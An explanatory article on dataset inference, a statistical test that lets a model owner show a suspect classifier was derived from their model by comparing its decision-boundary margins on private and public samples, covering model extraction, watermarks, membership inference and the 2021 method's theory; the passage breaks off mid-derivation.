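# Dataset inference: testing whether a model was stolen by comparing its margins on private and public samples

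## Stolen models and how owners tried to prove theft before 2021

Dataset inference is a statistical test for the owner of a machine-learning model who suspects that someone else's model derives from it. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced the test in *Dataset Inference* (2021) for classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To train a classifier, a developer runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels match the correct ones on a large set of examples. Collecting and labelling the examples is expensive, as is the computing, and copying a trained model is much cheaper.

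A stolen copy of a model can have a different architecture and entirely different parameters from the original. An honest competitor's model, trained on similar data, will also give mostly the same answers, so agreement between two models is weak evidence of theft. Dataset inference instead tests whether the suspect model's behaviour shows a trace of the owner's private training examples.

### Three routes to a copy

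The easiest way to steal a model requires only its public interface. In model extraction, a thief sends inputs to the owner's model, records the answers, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs. The owner's model labels the inputs, so the thief only has to find them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies selling machine learning as a service, and then copied them through the public interface. Copying one Amazon model, a digit classifier, took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

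Those models were simple, and the services returned a confidence value with each label. For a logistic regression (a basic two-class model), that value is $c = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ and $\beta$ are the secret parameters. This can be rearranged into a linear equation, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = w \cdot x + \beta$. If the input has $d$ features, there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are usually enough to solve for the whole model. When the confidence values were hidden, the attack needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but for several kinds of model the copies still matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs.

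Copying a larger model requires training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is a routine and legitimate technique, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it to copy abilities of its Claude language models, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

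A second kind of thief has the model itself. An insider may have leaked it, or the owner may have released it for academic use and forbidden commercial use. This thief can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on other data, or can distil it without any real data by training a new model on its responses to synthetic inputs. A third kind of thief has the training data. This thief can train a new model on it from scratch, choosing the design that seems least likely to attract attention, or can use the owner's model as a teacher on the same data.

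These routes produce very different copies. A fine-tuned copy starts from the owner's parameters, while a model trained from scratch on stolen data shares none of them. An extracted copy also shares none, and may not have been trained on any of the owner's examples. Maini and colleagues argue that all these copies contain information that came directly or indirectly from the owner's training set.

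Access matters to the investigator as much as to the thief. Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if a user can download it and run it locally, and black-box if the user can only send queries and read the answers. An owner with white-box access can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to an input changes the output fastest, while one with black-box access may get only a label. An owner who has just found a suspicious service online usually has only black-box access, and might need a court or another neutral arbiter to get more.

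Model extraction is hard to block because a thief's queries can look just like a customer's, and making the answers less precise worsens the service for both. Most of the effort before 2021 therefore went into proving theft after it had happened.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a response that the owner plants in the model. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, chose a secret "trigger set" of images, gave them wrong labels, and trained the model to return those labels. To check a suspect model, the owner queries it with the trigger images. An independent model, whose maker never used the owner's data or model, should match the planted labels only by chance, or about one time in ten if there are ten classes and the labels were chosen at random. A long run of matches is therefore strong evidence of theft.

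A fingerprint is a trait that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the model to use one. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, searched for inputs close to the line where the owner's model switches from one label to another, and recorded the label it gave to each. This line falls in different places for separately trained models, so they tend to give these inputs different labels.

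Maini and colleagues objected that watermarks lower accuracy, require retraining, and may not survive extraction. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Adi and colleagues found no noticeable effect on the model's main task. Cao and colleagues, who considered even a 1% loss intolerable in medicine or finance, pointed to an earlier scheme that lowered accuracy by half a percentage point when its designers put only 20 watermarks into a model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The complaint about retraining is harder to dispute, because adding a watermark to a finished model requires further training, which is awkward if the model is already in service.

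Extraction is the serious problem, and Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, give a small example that shows why. Take a classifier with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The right answer is 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise. The owner plants a watermark: the model must also answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that no ordinary input has. A thief who queries with ordinary inputs and trains a copy gets roughly

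$$\sigma(0.96\,x_1 + 1.08\,x_2 - 1),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as the answer 1. On ordinary inputs this is almost exactly right. The network treats negative inputs as zero, though, so at $x_2 = -1$ its output is at most $\sigma(0.96 - 1) = \sigma(-0.04)$, just under 0.5. The copy answers 0 and the watermark is gone. The thief did not have to know it was there. Because the watermark sits apart from the real task, it does the owner's accuracy little harm, and for the same reason a thief who copies only the real task leaves it behind.

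To help watermarks survive model extraction, Jia and colleagues trained the model to represent watermarks and ordinary examples with the same internal features, which makes it hard to copy one without the other. Extracted copies kept more than 38% of the planted answers on average, compared with less than 10% at best for the ordinary watermarks tested. The method reduced accuracy by an average of up to 0.81 percentage points.

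Early fingerprints had trouble with extraction too. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) tested IPGuard on copies made by retraining on the answers of the owner's model. IPGuard scored 0.63 at telling copies from independent models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The paper's own method scored 1.0. In that method, the owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent models, then searches for slightly altered inputs that cause the same mistake in the original and its copies but not in the independent models. It failed against thieves who trained their copy to resist such inputs, and against some who started from a model already trained on other images. Still, it did not reduce the model's accuracy or require any change to the model, so the complaints of 2021 apply much less to fingerprints than to watermarks.

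Later work supports the third complaint against watermarks. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), extraction reduced trigger-set matches to chance level on all four datasets and for every type of model, including conventional neural networks. Some watermarks do survive extraction, but *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy losses of 1.5% to over 10% for three of them and showed that a thief could later remove them from the copy.

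### Why one example proves little

Researchers were already studying membership inference, which means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training set. The original concern was privacy. If a hospital trains a model on the records of HIV patients, anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic technique, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on known data, records each one's confidence on examples from inside and outside its training set, and trains a second classifier to tell the two cases apart.

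This works well on a model that overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. A model that generalises well performs almost equally well on both, so the attacker has little evidence to use. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) cites results in which attacks on large models with large training sets barely beat random guessing. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) points out that models that do not overfit can still leak a small subset of their training data.

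Even an attack with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time. Let $p$ be the share of candidate examples that really are members, $TPR$ the share of members that the attack names, and $FPR$ the share of non-members that it names by mistake. The share of its accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{p \times TPR}{p \times TPR + (1-p) \times FPR}.$$

Jebreel and colleagues use $p = 10\%$ as a realistic figure. An attack that correctly flags 5% of members and wrongly flags only 1% of non-members would then be right about 36% of the time when it flags a sample as a member.

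Membership inference can also fail to prove theft when the thief used extraction. The copy may never have been trained on the owner's private examples, so even a perfect membership test would correctly give a negative result. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *MOVE* that plain membership inference does poorly against extracted models, most probably because these models differ so much from the original despite behaving similarly.

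The owner's one advantage over the privacy attacker is having the whole training set. A guess that is right 53% of the time is useless for a single example but quite informative over several thousand independent ones. Maini and colleagues therefore pool a weak signal, distance from the decision boundary, over many examples and give no verdict on any single one.

### Decision boundary and margin

Red and blue dots on a sheet of paper can represent examples from two classes. A classifier for these dots is a line across the sheet, with everything on one side labelled red and everything on the other side blue. This line is called the decision boundary. A dot's margin is its shortest distance to the line, which is the size of the smallest change to the example that would flip its label. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where the boundary is a curved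 surface. With ten classes, each photograph has a separate distance to each of its nine wrong labels.

Training tends to enlarge the margins of the examples it uses. The usual training objective keeps improving as the model grows more confident, even after an example is on the correct side of the boundary, so the algorithm keeps pushing the boundary away from the training examples. An example outside the training set may benefit from lying near training examples of its own class, but the algorithm doesn't move the boundary for it. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot explain this in *Is this model mine?*, a plain-language account of their method, and add that margins vary a great deal between individual examples. A training photograph of an odd-looking cat can easily be closer to the boundary than a new photograph of an ordinary one, so the difference shows up in averages.

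For a copy made by extraction, the effect is indirect at best. The thief's model learns the shape of the owner's decision boundary from the answers of the owner's model, and it may also keep the owner's private examples far from that boundary. The claim that this happens strongly enough to measure is empirical.

### What a p-value can and cannot establish

Two averages almost always differ a little by luck, so an investigator uses a hypothesis test to judge whether a difference is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. The test starts from a null hypothesis, which the investigator hopes to rule out. Here the null hypothesis is that the suspect model places private samples (examples from the owner's secret training set) no further from its boundary, on average, than public samples (comparable examples that neither party trained on). The test is one-sided because only larger margins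 for the private samples would suggest theft.

The t-test divides the difference between the averages by the amount of random variation to expect in it. With $k$ samples in each group and a standard deviation of $s$ in both,

$$t = \frac{\text{private average} - \text{public average}}{s\sqrt{2/k}}.$$

Suppose the private samples average 1.2, the public ones average 1.0, and $s$ is 0.5. With ten samples in each group, $t$ is about 0.9 and the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, is about 19%. With 50 in each group, $t$ is 2 and the p-value is about 2.4%. With 200, the p-value is below 0.01%. The investigator fixes a threshold beforehand, often 5% or 1%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it.

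The test can wrongly flag an independent model as stolen (a false positive) or miss a stolen one (a false negative). The threshold limits only false positives, and only when the null hypothesis holds for independent models. A p-value above the threshold doesn't show that a model is independent, since the owner may have used too few samples, so Maini and colleagues call such a result inconclusive.

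A p-value is not the probability that the suspect model was not stolen, although Maini and colleagues' plain-language account wrongly describes it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If an owner tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are stolen, at a threshold of 1%, the test will wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. If it also flags 8 of the stolen models, more than half of the flagged models were not stolen, even though each has a p-value below 0.01.

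The owner also can't tell from a small p-value why the averages differ. If the owner's private photographs are clearer than the public ones, an independent model may well have larger margins on them too, and the test will reject the null hypothesis even though nothing was stolen. The owner can conclude that the model is stolen only if the two sets of samples are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them should leave the statistics unchanged for an independent model.

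## How the 2021 test works, step by step

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot start by restricting what an owner may claim. The owner fixes a false positive rate $\alpha$, which is the share of independent models that the owner is prepared to accuse wrongly, and may reveal at most $k$ examples from the secret training set. Given a suspect model $f$, the owner then has to return one of two verdicts:

$$V(f, \alpha, k) \in \{1, \varnothing\}.$$

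The verdict $1$ means "stolen", i.e. that part of the owner's private knowledge went into the training of $f$. The owner may return it only if the procedure would do so for less than a fraction $\alpha$ of independent models. The only other verdict, $\varnothing$, means "inconclusive" rather than "innocent".

Maini and colleagues include the limit on false positives in the definition because an accusation would probably lead to legal action. They use the term "private knowledge" rather than "private data" so that the definition also covers extracted copies. They concede that nobody can define this knowledge concretely, and treat the training set as the only part an owner can identify.

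Under the definition, the possible suspects are all classifiers trained on samples from the same distribution as the owner's data. This includes the model of an honest competitor who collected similar photographs for the same task, so the limit $\alpha$ should protect that model.

In the 2021 paper, a game measures how well an owner can identify stolen models. A coin toss decides whether the owner is given a model trained on the private data or one drawn from all classifiers for the task, and the owner wins only by correctly identifying a stolen model. An owner who accused everybody would get the best possible score, so only the limit $\alpha$ prevents that strategy.

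### The order of work

Working alone with the original model, the owner first measures how far some private and some public samples lie from the model's decision boundaries. The owner then uses these measurements to train the scorer, a small network that tells the two groups apart.

Maini and colleagues' plain-language account then lists four steps for testing a suspect model. The owner draws samples from both groups, measures their margins on the suspect model, converts each sample's measurements into a single score, and compares the two groups' average scores with a t-test. The owner already knows which samples are private, and is testing whether the suspect model behaves differently on the two groups.

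### MinGD: measuring margins with full access

MinGD is the method for an owner who can inspect the suspect model's parameters. Maini and colleagues have in mind a dispute before a court or another neutral arbiter, with both parties handing over their models. For a photograph $x$ and a target class $t$, the owner looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the suspect model answer $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \Delta(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

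Here $\Delta$ is a distance, $n$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each pixel value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The search starts at the original photograph. At every step the computer computes the gradient, changes the photograph slightly in the direction that brings the model closest to outputting the label $t$, and checks the label. The search stops as soon as the label is $t$, or after 500 steps.

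The owner repeats the search with three definitions of distance, called norms. Suppose a change alters three pixel values by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 0.5. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.01+0.04+0.04} = 0.3$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, 0.2. A faint haze over the whole photograph is therefore small under $\ell_\infty$ and large under $\ell_1$, while a single bright dot is large under $\ell_\infty$ and small under $\ell_1$. The 2021 test used steps of 0.1 for $\ell_1$, 0.01 for $\ell_2$ and 0.001 for $\ell_\infty$, so 500 steps of the $\ell_\infty$ search can't change any pixel value by more than 0.5.

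On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ten targets and three norms give 30 distances. Only nine of the ten labels are wrong, so the count seems to include the photograph's own class, which is at distance zero if the model labels the photograph correctly. The 30 distances form the margin vector, which the authors call an "embedding". CIFAR100 has 100 classes, but the authors searched only towards the ten that the model considered most likely, which again gives 30 distances.

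A MinGD distance is an upper bound on the sample's true distance to the decision boundary, because the search finds a change that alters the model's prediction, but a smaller one may exist.

### Blind Walk: measuring margins from labels alone

Blind Walk is for an owner with black-box access. It needs only the label that the service returns for each input:

1. Draw a random direction $\delta$, meaning a small random change to every pixel value.
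2. Query the suspect model with $x+\delta$, $x+2\delta$, $x+3\delta$ and so on.
3. Stop when the label is no longer the correct one, and record the distance from $x$.

If the model's label hasn't changed after 50 steps, the owner stops, knowing only that the boundary is further away in that direction. If the model mislabels the original photograph, the walk ends at zero steps. Models tend to be more accurate on their training examples than on new ones, so this ordinary difference in accuracy also affects the distances.

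The owner takes ten walks with each of three kinds of random noise. Uniform noise draws every pixel's change evenly from a fixed range, Gaussian noise draws it from a bell curve, and Laplace noise draws it from a curve with a sharper peak and longer tails. The authors measured the uniform walks with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the Gaussian walks with $\ell_2$ and the Laplace walks with $\ell_1$. Each norm suits its noise because all changes of the same size in that norm are equally likely. The result is again a vector of 30 numbers. Each Blind Walk number is the distance to whichever wrong class came up, while each MinGD number is the distance to one particular class, so an owner who wants to use both methods needs a separate scorer for each.

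These walks are much longer than the distance to the nearest boundary. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so only a tiny part of a random step points towards the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a walk that reached it would typically cover about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the true margin, and half of the walks would move away from the boundary and never reach it. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, reran the test with Blind Walk and found that the walks changed the photographs by 0.12 on average under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. That is about 31 of the 255 brightness levels, which a person would easily notice.

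### Why the cruder method usually does better

In most of the 2021 experiments, Blind Walk separated private and public samples better than MinGD, even though MinGD requires full access to the model and Blind Walk does not. In one of the exceptions, MinGD needed half as many private samples as Blind Walk.

Maini and colleagues suggest two reasons: gradient searches are sensitive to numerical problems, and the two methods measure different things. MinGD looks for the worst case, which is the nearest point at which the model gives the target label, while Blind Walk samples what happens in an average direction.

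The distinction matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers have long known how to construct them even from a model's own training photographs. Training may push the boundary away from a photograph in nearly every direction and still leave a few directions in which a wrong class is very close. MinGD finds those directions, so if training examples and new examples both have them, the smallest distances will look much the same in the two groups, even when the typical distances differ. A random walk will almost certainly miss them, so its length reflects the distance to the boundary in more typical directions.

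This explanation fits the geometry. If the boundary were flat, the average distance would be a fixed multiple of the smallest one and neither method would have an advantage, so any real difference must come from the boundary's shape. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the paper reports no experiment that separates the effect of the pits from that of the numerical problems.

### From 30 distances to one score

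The owner now has 30 numbers for each sample and needs to combine them into one. Maini and colleagues train the scorer (their "confidence regressor") to do this. It is a two-layer network that uses the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They don't simply average the numbers because an $\ell_1$ distance can be hundreds of times as large as an $\ell_\infty$ distance for the same change, so the $\ell_1$ distances would dominate the average.

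The training data for the scorer are margin vectors measured on the owner's own model, where the owner knows for certain which samples were training examples. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -b \cdot g(v),$$

where $v$ is a margin vector, $g(v)$ is its score, and $b$ is 1 for a public sample and −1 for a private one. For a public sample the loss falls as the score rises, and for a private sample it falls as the score falls. A low score therefore means that a sample looks like a training example. If the tanh comes last in the network, all scores lie between −1 and 1 and the two group averages can't differ by more than 2. The largest difference in the paper, 1.967 for the owner's own model, is consistent with that.

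Anyone who goes back to the original documents will find the signs confusing. In one section of the paper the authors label private samples 1 and public samples 0, and in another they use −1 and 1. They also switch which of the two lists of scores is the private one. In Maini and colleagues' slides the null hypothesis has the opposite direction, as if private samples should score higher. The procedure works either way as long as the owner sticks to one convention. The one that fits the published results is

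$$\Delta\mu = \text{mean score of public samples} - \text{mean score of private samples}.$$

This is the gap, and it is positive when the private samples look like training data.

Once the scorer is trained, the owner applies it unchanged to margin vectors from the suspect model. The scorer was trained only on margin vectors from the owner's original model, where the difference between private and public samples should be clearest.

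### The t-test, with an invented example

The null hypothesis is that $\Delta\mu$ is zero or negative, and the alternative is that it is positive. The owner scores $k$ private and $k$ public samples on the suspect model and computes

$$t = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{public}}^2 + s_{\text{private}}^2)/k}},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores in each group, a measure of how widely they scatter. This is the same kind of t-test as for raw margins. The subtraction runs the other way, public minus private, because the scorer gives training examples low scores.

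The following numbers are invented. An owner tests a suspect model with five private and five public samples and gets these scores:

| Group | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.075 |
| Public | −0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.115 |

The gap is $0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.5$. The denominator is $\sqrt{(0.115+0.075)/5} \approx 0.195$, so $t \approx 2.56$. Ten scores and two estimated means leave eight degrees of freedom, and the t-distribution then gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.017. The owner would report the model as stolen if they had set $\alpha$ at 5%, but would have to report an inconclusive result if they had set it at 1%.

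The groups overlap, because the private sample with a score of 0.1 looks less like a training example than two of the public ones do. Membership inference on that sample alone would have given the wrong answer, but the averages are far enough apart to count as evidence. If the two rows had been swapped, so that the private samples scored higher, the p-value would have been about 0.98 and the verdict "inconclusive".

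### Pooling 100 tests

With so few samples, the p-value depends a good deal on which ones the owner happens to draw. Maini and colleagues therefore repeated every test in their experiments 100 times, drawing samples at random with replacement, and pooled the p-values by taking their harmonic mean:

$$p_{H} = \frac{100}{\frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{p_{100}}}.$$

They then repeated the whole exercise 40 times to get confidence intervals.

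Wilson (2019) developed the method in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* with genetics in mind, where a single study may involve millions of overlapping tests. Fisher's method, the best-known way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated draws from the same data depend on each other in ways that nobody knows exactly. The harmonic mean tolerates a good deal of dependence.

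The smallest p-values dominate a harmonic mean. Suppose that 99 of the 100 tests give a p-value of 0.5 and one gives 0.0001. The ordinary average is 0.495, but the harmonic mean is $100/(198 + 10{,}000) \approx 0.0098$, so one extreme draw is enough to bring the pooled value below 1%.

This makes the pooled value slightly too lenient if the owner compares it directly with $\alpha$. Wilson calculated corrected thresholds. For 100 tests, the pooled value must be below 0.036 for a true false positive rate of 5%, and below 0.0092 for 1%. The 0.0098 above would therefore pass at 1% only without the correction. In *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that, for independent p-values and several kinds of dependent ones, the uncorrected harmonic mean falls below any given threshold more often than it should, and that no single correction factor is large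 enough for every number of tests. They recommend combining p-values with the Simes method or the Cauchy combination method instead, which perform about as well and stay valid under many forms of dependence.

Maini and colleagues don't mention a correction. By Wilson's figures, the error is small at 100 tests and wouldn't matter for a p-value of one in ten thousand, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

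The resampling raises a bigger problem for an owner who has promised to reveal only $k$ samples. If each of the 100 repeats draws ten new samples from the whole training set, a "ten-sample" test may use close to 1,000 private examples. If all the repeats draw from the same ten, they add no information about the suspect model, and the harmonic mean gives most weight to the draws that look worst for that model. The paper's description fits either reading. In a real dispute, the owner could avoid the problem by running the t-test once on the revealed samples.

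### What the test costs

Maini and colleagues estimate that Blind Walk needs under 30,000 queries for 100 samples, which is under 300 per sample, or under ten for each of the 30 walks. If every walk ran the full 50 steps, the total would be 150,000, so the lower figure implies that most walks end early. The t-test uses as many public samples as private ones, so 100 samples are enough for a test with 50 private examples. A test with ten private examples would take about 6,000 queries. For comparison, the thieves in the paper's extraction experiments on CIFAR10 had half a million images to train their copies with.

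The owner can save queries by taking fewer walks. For most kinds of theft tested in the paper, ten distances per sample were enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, which would bring the total for 100 samples to under 10,000 queries. Beyond ten distances, testing a new sample gave much more information than taking more walks from an old one. But testing more samples exposes more of the owner's private data, because every walk from a private photograph sends slightly altered versions of it to the suspected thief.

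MinGD requires no queries to a service, since the arbiter has the model, but it takes up to 15,000 gradient steps per sample (30 searches of up to 500 steps each). With either method the owner trains only the scorer, whereas the fingerprinting method of Lukas and colleagues needed 36 additional classifiers.

### What the test assumes

The test depends on seven assumptions. If an assumption about the data is wrong, the owner may accuse an honest developer. If one about training or copying is wrong, the more likely error is a missed theft.

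1. The private data are secret. If the owner's photographs came from a public website, a competitor may have lawfully downloaded the same ones. The test would then be right that the competitor's model had trained on them, and the owner would be wrong to call it theft.

2. The public samples are exchangeable with the private ones, and the suspect model has not trained on them. The authors could rely on benchmarks that somebody had already divided into training and test photographs. An owner in practice would have to set aside a random part of the collection before training the model, and keep that part secret too. If the suspect model has trained on the public samples, their margins grow as well, and the gap shrinks or turns negative. Szyller and colleagues point out that this was the case for the "independent" model in the original experiments, which had trained on the public samples.

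3. The suspect model has the same classes as the owner's. A Blind Walk ends when the label is no longer the correct one, so both parties have to agree on what the correct label is. If the suspect model has separate classes for vans and trucks and the owner's model does not, some walks will end at a boundary that has no counterpart in the owner's model. MinGD needs a matching list of target classes for the same reason.

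4. Training leaves a margin gap. The authors prove this for a simple linear model. Xue, Sun and colleagues rely on a similar effect in IMIA, a membership inference attack that counts how many iterations it takes to turn a sample into an adversarial example. The owner can check this assumption before accusing anyone, by measuring the gap on the original model with samples that played no part in training the scorer.

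5. Copying passes the gap on. This is least certain for extraction. Maini and colleagues expect the trace to fade if a thief goes on to train the copy with different data, and regard this as acceptable because it raises the cost of theft. An owner can test this assumption too, by extracting a copy of the original model and running the test on it.

6. The scorer transfers from the owner's model to the suspect model. The suspect model may have another architecture and much larger or smaller margins overall. Because the owner compares private and public samples on the same suspect model, a moderate shift that affects both groups equally largely cancels out. A large one may push nearly all the scores to the same end of the scale and hide the gap. In their plain-language account, Maini and colleagues suggest training the scorer on several kinds of stolen model to make it more robust.

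7. The suspect's operator does not alter the answers for the test. Thirty straight walks from the same photograph make a recognisable pattern, and an operator who noticed it could block the account or return misleading labels. An operator appearing before an arbiter could hand over a different model from the one in service. Hiding or rounding the confidence values would achieve nothing against Blind Walk, which uses only the labels.

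## What the linear theory proves, and what it needs

Maini and colleagues prove that training leaves a margin gap in a linear classifier simple enough to solve by hand. They use the same classifier to argue that dataset inference works where membership inference fails. The proof is sound, but the argument holds only if the owner reveals the entire training set.

### A classifier with signal and noise

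In the linear theory, every input has two parts. The signal part is $x_1 = y \cdot u$, where $y$ is the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed list of $K$ numbers. Anyone who knew $u$ could label every input perfectly from this part alone. The noise part, $x_2$, is $D$ random numbers drawn independently of the label from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. In a photograph of a cat, the signal would be the cat and the noise would be the pattern of the carpet.

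The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2.$$

The linear classifier answers $+1$ if the total $f(x)$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin is $y f(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is correct. The margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and the factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

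Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through the $m$ private examples once, trying to make $y f(x)$ as large as possible. The gradient of $y f(x)$ with respect to the weights is $y x$, so at a learning rate of 1 each example simply adds $y x$ to the weights. After one pass they are

$$w_1 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,(y_i u) = m u, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\, x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal adds up without cancelling because $y_i \cdot y_i$ is always 1. The noise partly cancels, but the sum still contains the noise of every private example. These noise weights are the only part of the model that contains information about individual examples.

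### The gap is a point's product with itself

The margin of any input is now

$$y f(x) = m|u|^2 + y\, w_2 \cdot x_2.$$

The first term is the same for every input. For a fresh input, the second term multiplies two unrelated random vectors, so it is zero on average. For training example $j$ it is not, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise:

$$y_j\, w_2 \cdot x_2^{(j)} = |x_2^{(j)}|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} y_i y_j\, x_2^{(i)} \cdot x_2^{(j)}.$$

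The sum on the right is again zero on average. The term $|x_2^{(j)}|^2$ is the squared length of the example's noise, which is a sum of $D$ squares, each averaging $\sigma^2$. The expected margin of a training example therefore exceeds that of a fresh one by exactly $D\sigma^2$. This is Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper.

In an invented case with two training examples and two noise dimensions, the first example has label $+1$ and noise $(1, -1)$, and the second has label $-1$ and noise $(0.5, 2)$. Then $w_2 = (1,-1) - (0.5, 2) = (0.5, -3)$, and the noise adds $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$ to the first example's margin. The example's product with itself contributes 2, which is the systematic part, and its product with the other example contributes 1.5 by chance, after accounting for the label. The chance part is already nearly as large as the systematic part with two examples, and it is far larger with thousands.

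The gap doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the strength of the signal. Training for longer wouldn't make the gap easier to detect, because a second pass would add the same vectors again and double every margin, including its random part.

### Why one margin reveals almost nothing

Maini and colleagues illustrate the theory with $m = 50{,}000$ training examples, $K = 100$ and $D = 900$, which they consider roughly similar to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Setting $\sigma^2 = 1$ for convenience makes the gap 900. Each of the 900 noise weights is a sum of 50,000 random numbers and so has variance 50,000. The margin of a fresh input therefore has a standard deviation of

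$$\sigma^2\sqrt{mD} = \sqrt{50{,}000 \times 900} \approx 6{,}708.$$

The gap is only 0.134 standard deviations, or $\sqrt{D/m}$.

Theorem 2 concerns an attacker who has to guess from one margin whether an example was in the training set. The game follows *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, in which *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) tied membership attacks to overfitting and tested one that needs a single query and a threshold. A coin toss decides whether the attacker gets a training example or a fresh one. The best threshold is halfway between the two expected margins, and the attacker is then right with probability

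$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{D/m}\right) = \Phi(0.067) \approx 0.527,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$.

The paper prints 0.526 for this example, but the formula in its Theorem 2, $\Phi(\sqrt{D/(2m)})$, gives 0.538. The discrepancy comes from the proof, which bounds the attacker's success by the probability that a random training example has a larger margin than a random fresh one. That probability is the success rate in an easier game, where the attacker sees one example of each kind and must tell them apart. So 0.538 is a valid upper bound for the coin-toss game, though the theorem presents it as the exact value.

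A cleverer attacker would do no better. Divided by $m$, the noise weights are the average of the vectors $y\,x_2$ over the training set. In *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, Azize and Basu (2024) measure how much an average leaks about one example by the example's squared distance from the true mean, in units of the standard deviation, divided by the number of examples. For a typical example here, the leakage is $D/m = 0.018$. The best possible test compares the likelihood of the observed average with and without the example. With a leakage of 0.018, its success rate is again about 0.527.

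Maini, Yaghini and Papernot summarise Theorem 2 as showing that membership inference approaches a coin toss as the training set grows. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "near impossibility result" but notes that it comes from a simplified model. The result depends on $D$ staying fixed while $m$ grows. If there were as many noise dimensions as training examples, the same threshold would succeed 69% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) describes the same boundary for averages of bell-curve data, where even an attacker who knows the distribution perfectly needs a number of dimensions at least comparable to the number of training examples. In the 2021 example, the number of dimensions is less than a fiftieth of the number of training examples.

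The theorem is also about typical examples. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object to judging attacks by average accuracy, because an attack can be poor on average and still identify a few members with confidence. They recommend counting how many members an attack catches at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. In the linear model, the attacker does barely better than chance by that measure too, since a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of fresh inputs would catch only 0.16% of training examples. But the model's noise vectors all have nearly the same length, and real data include outliers. By Azize and Basu's measure, a training example with noise ten times the usual length would leak a hundred times as much, and an attacker could recognise it about 75% of the time.

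### Averaging over the whole training set

In Theorem 3, the owner computes the suspect model's mean margin on all $m$ private samples and on $m$ fresh public ones, then takes the difference. The expected difference is $D\sigma^2$ if the suspect model trained on the private set. It is zero if the suspect is an independent model trained on a different set of $m$ examples.

The difference between one private margin and one public margin has a variance of about $2mD\sigma^4$. Averaging $m$ such differences divides this by $m$ and leaves $2D\sigma^4$, so the size of the training set drops out. With the threshold halfway, at $D\sigma^2/2$, the owner is right with probability

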